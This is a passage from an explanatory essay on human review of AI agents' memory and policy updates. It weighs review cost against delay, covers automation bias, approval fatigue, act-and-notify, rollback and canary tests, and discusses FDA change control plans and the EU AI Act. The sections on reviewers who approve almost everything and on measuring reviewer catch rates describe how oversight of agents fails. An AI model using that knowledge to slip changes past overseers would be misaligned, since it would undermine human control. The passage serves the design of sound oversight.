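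Still, senior approval was a heavy requirement for a message meant to tell specialists about an article they might want to follow up. If a false alert took each of the panel's 982 subscribers two minutes, it would waste about 33 hours of work. That waste matters, but a day's delay in warning about an epidemic could do much more harm, so in the rule's terms *H* was modest and *D* was potentially huge.

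A false alert was harder to correct abroad because foreign subscribers didn't receive the daily report, which would probably carry the correction. Sending corrections to everyone who got the alert would have lowered *H* and weakened the case for senior approval. Under written procedures the agency introduced in autumn 2020, the analysts on shift consult a senior epidemiologist and then give a director a brief spoken justification. Bloodworth and colleagues suggest considering whether the service's own manager could approve alerts instead.

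### Reviewers who approve everything

Review can also fail because the reviewer approves nearly everything. If 92% of the changes an agent proposes are real, a reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 92% of the time. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of the false changes and rejects no real ones, about 98% of the changes they approve are real. An auditor who looked at 20 approved changes might not be able to tell the two reviewers apart.

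People rely too much on automated advice even when trying to judge a case themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, and reading a mammogram differs from approving a refund limit. Still, the results suggest that a *d* of 80% is optimistic for a reviewer who sees the agent's conclusion first.

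Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Doctors who prescribe by computer get frequent warnings about drug safety, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of those warnings were unimportant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But doctors who get used to overriding unimportant warnings may also override the rare serious one.

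Reviewing fewer changes can prevent more harm if the reviewer spends longer on the serious ones. Suppose the agent proposes 320 changes a day, each 92% likely to be real. If false, 32 of them would each do $5,000 of harm, and the other 288 would each do $50. A reviewer who checks them all in eight hours has 90 seconds for each and catches perhaps 20% of the false ones, which prevents about $2,800 of harm a day on average. If the reviewer instead spends the same eight hours on the 32 serious changes, at 15 minutes each, and catches 80% of the false ones, the review prevents about $10,200 of harm a day on average and delays only a tenth as many changes.

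The reviewer also has to understand the decision. The GPHIN panel spoke to senior managers who directly oversaw the service but couldn't describe what its alerts were for or who received them. A manager in that position can reject a proposal to be safe, or approve it out of trust, but can't judge it. To judge a change to a refund limit, the reviewer needs the old and new values, the original source and its date, and the stored rules that would change. Opening the source before reading the agent's conclusion probably also helps.

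Operators can measure *d* by occasionally adding a false change to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 50 false changes, *d* is probably between 67% and 89%. If the reviewer catches almost none, review adds delay and gives the shop almost no protection.

### Between full review and none

An agent has options between waiting for a person and simply acting on the new information. Most of them work by lowering one of the quantities in the rule.

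The agent can update its memory without acting on the change. It records the 14-day limit as unconfirmed and drafts its new replies, but keeps using the old rule until a person agrees. The delay still harms the shop as much as before, but the reviewer sees exactly what would change, and the agent can switch as soon as the answer comes. Whenever the agent copies the entry, it has to copy the "unconfirmed" mark too.

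The agent can act without review if a limit on its actions keeps the possible harm below the $522 break-even point. For example, if acting on a false change could do $5,000 of harm, a cap on payments might reduce this to $500. The cap has to cover all the harm the agent can do. A daily limit on refunds doesn't reduce the harm to customers whom the agent wrongly denies a refund.

It can also act and notify, which means applying the change at once and telling a person, who can reverse it. Let *W* be the harm that a false change does before the person reverses it. Compared with reviewing first, the shop avoids the delay but suffers *W* whenever the change is false and the reviewer catches it. Acting and notifying is therefore cheaper when

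p·D > (1 − p)·d·W.

With the same figures as before, *W* has to be below about $288. If the reviewer reads the message within an hour and the agent has made only one wrong $20 refund by then, the shop should choose this arrangement over review in advance. If the first wrong action could cost $5,000, notifying the reviewer promptly won't help. If the agent sends many such messages, people may stop reading them, which is another form of approval fatigue.

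An agent with many cases can test a change on a small share of them first. It might apply the new limit to 5% of requests and compare the results with the rest. If the change is false, the test harms only 5% of customers. The refund agent handles too few cases for this. At ten refunds a day, 5% is one refund every two days, so collecting the 90 reviews that a CUSUM needed to detect a higher rejection rate would take six months. An agent with 10,000 refunds a day would collect them in under five hours, if finance could review them that quickly. The test also requires a result that shows which limit is right. If finance applies the old limit by mistake, the test will wrongly favour the old limit.

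Finally, the software can roll a change back automatically when a measure such as the rate of complaints passes a threshold. This shortens the time a false change is in use, but it can undo a true one. If the managers really do cut the limit from 60 days to 14, customers will complain, and an agent that takes the complaints as proof of an error will start paying refunds the shop doesn't owe. A safer rollback puts the affected refunds on hold and asks a person which rule is right, though it can't recover refunds already paid.

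These arrangements work well together. For example, the shop could let the agent apply a confirmed limit immediately and message the manager, cap refunds made under an unconfirmed limit, and require approval before the agent reopens old cases.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar choice. A manufacturer normally needs a new decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making certain changes to a device already on the market. If software learns from new data every month, reviewing each update separately could take longer than the update stays useful.

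Since December 2022, U.S. law has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they plan to make to a device. If the FDA approves the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and may require the manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

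Another condition protects against gradual drift. A company can get some devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. It must compare the new device with the earlier device's original version, from before any changes under that device's plan. Otherwise, each new device could differ slightly from a version that had already changed.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment, and states that its recommendations aren't binding. According to Healthcare Dive, changes have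 to stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer should specify whether they will happen automatically or by hand.

The shop could write a similar plan for its agent, although no law requires one. The agent may change the refund limit to any whole number of days from 7 to 90 if it reads the number on the policy page twice, an hour apart, and then handles 20 test cases correctly. A person reviews any other change. If a manager takes four hours to write and check the plan, at $60 an hour, it costs $240. Reviewing each policy change separately costs $35 a month, made up of $15 in time and $20 in delay, so the plan pays for itself in about seven months. It also reduces approval fatigue, because a person uses their judgement to set the conditions and then has fewer changes to approve.

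The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, a provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and has to assess it again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The refund agent that found its own misreading repeated in five old conversations had a simple form of this problem.

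Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. It also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require a person to approve every update. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

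### Does a memory update count as a change?

Both sets of rules are easier to apply to a model that its maker retrains than to an agent that updates its own memory. Suppose a hospital's agent advises on doses and records in its memory that the maximum dose of a drug has fallen from 40 to 20 milligrams. The model's weights stay the same, but the advice changes for every patient who takes the drug.

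The US statute refers to "a change to a device" and does not distinguish between weights and stored notes, so a memory update could qualify if the agent is a medical device. The FDA's guidance, as quoted by Clarkston Consulting, is narrower in one respect, because it defines automatic changes as modifications to the AI model that software carries out, also known as "continuous learning". A plan also generally covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Recording a new maximum dose might need one, but recording a patient's appointment time presumably would not.

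The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification likewise covers changes to the AI system, not only its model. A change counts if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A new dose limit from a source the provider had already named would probably not count. A note that led an agent meant only to check doses to start recommending treatments would probably count. It is less clear whether an agent that only saves notes "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4).

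On this reading, an update matters for its effect on the agent's behaviour, wherever the agent stores it. A manufacturer can avoid much of the uncertainty by listing in advance which facts the agent may update, from which sources and within what range. For the dose limit, the plan could let the agent immediately adopt a lower maximum from the national medicines regulator but require a pharmacist's approval for a higher one, since an overdose is usually harder to undo than an underdose.
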